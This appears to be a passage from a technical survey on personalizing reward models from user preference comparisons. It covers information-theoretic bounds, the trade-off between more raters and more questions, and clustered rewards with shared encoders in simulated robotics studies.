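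Learning a user's preferences takes a modest number of comparisons. At one bit per comparison, identifying one of 8,192 users takes at least 13 answers, and identifying one of Hwang and colleagues' 242 preferences takes at least eight. Each further feature that a user might like, dislike or ignore adds at most 1.6 bits. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), which also shares features across people, improved on a single common reward with fewer than 10 answers per user. Training a separate model for each person from so few answers worked badly.

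Finding the features in the first place takes more data, and above all more people. Barreto and colleagues bound the gap between a reward model's error on its training data and its error on new users. With m raters who each answer n questions, the main term is proportional to

√((W/n + B)/m),

where W is the average variance of the error within one person's answers and B is its variance between people. More questions per rater reduce only the first part. If W and B are equal, 1,000 raters with one question each give a main term about seven times smaller than 10 raters with 100 questions each. Rare preferences point the same way. If one person in ten cares about mug material, a random group of 10 raters has a 35 percent chance of including none of them.

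A robotics company may also have to test every policy it ships. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of powered exoskeletons, which companies must validate under US medical device rules. They compromise by sorting users into a few groups, each with its own reward and policy. The shared encoder learns to predict how the robot's state will change and uses no preference labels, so it can't lose a feature because most users don't care about it.

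The experiments used four simulated walking and running robots and 30 simulated users, who each labelled 50 or 100 short clips as good or bad. With error-free labels, dividing the users into three or five groups gave higher satisfaction than one pooled reward or a separate reward for each user, both on average and among the worst-off 30 percent. The shared encoder contributed to this. On the one-legged hopper, average satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.77 with the encoder and 0.64 with an ordinary network in its place. But on the four-legged ant, the worst-off users averaged 0.17, compared with 0.47 for all users, so using a few groups can still serve some people badly.

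The two studies test different kinds of disagreement. Barreto and colleagues' simulated users care about every property and disagree only about whether they want more or less of it. Kim and colleagues' users all want the same qualities, such as stability, but disagree about how much each one matters. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), another robot study, also uses simulated people, with up to 100 scripted users who differ over speed, energy use or height. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) evaluates how the people doing the teaching perceive the process. Bobu and colleagues provide better evidence that real people can share features, since their encoder was nearly as useful for people whose similarity answers it had not trained on as for those whose answers it had.

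Keeping every feature also gives a reward model more ways to go wrong, as the joint speeds did for Tien and colleagues' spinning robot arm. A designer can still safely remove differences that matter to nobody, such as camera noise. It is safer to leave the mug's material in the encoder and let each owner's answers set its weight, which will be zero for most owners.
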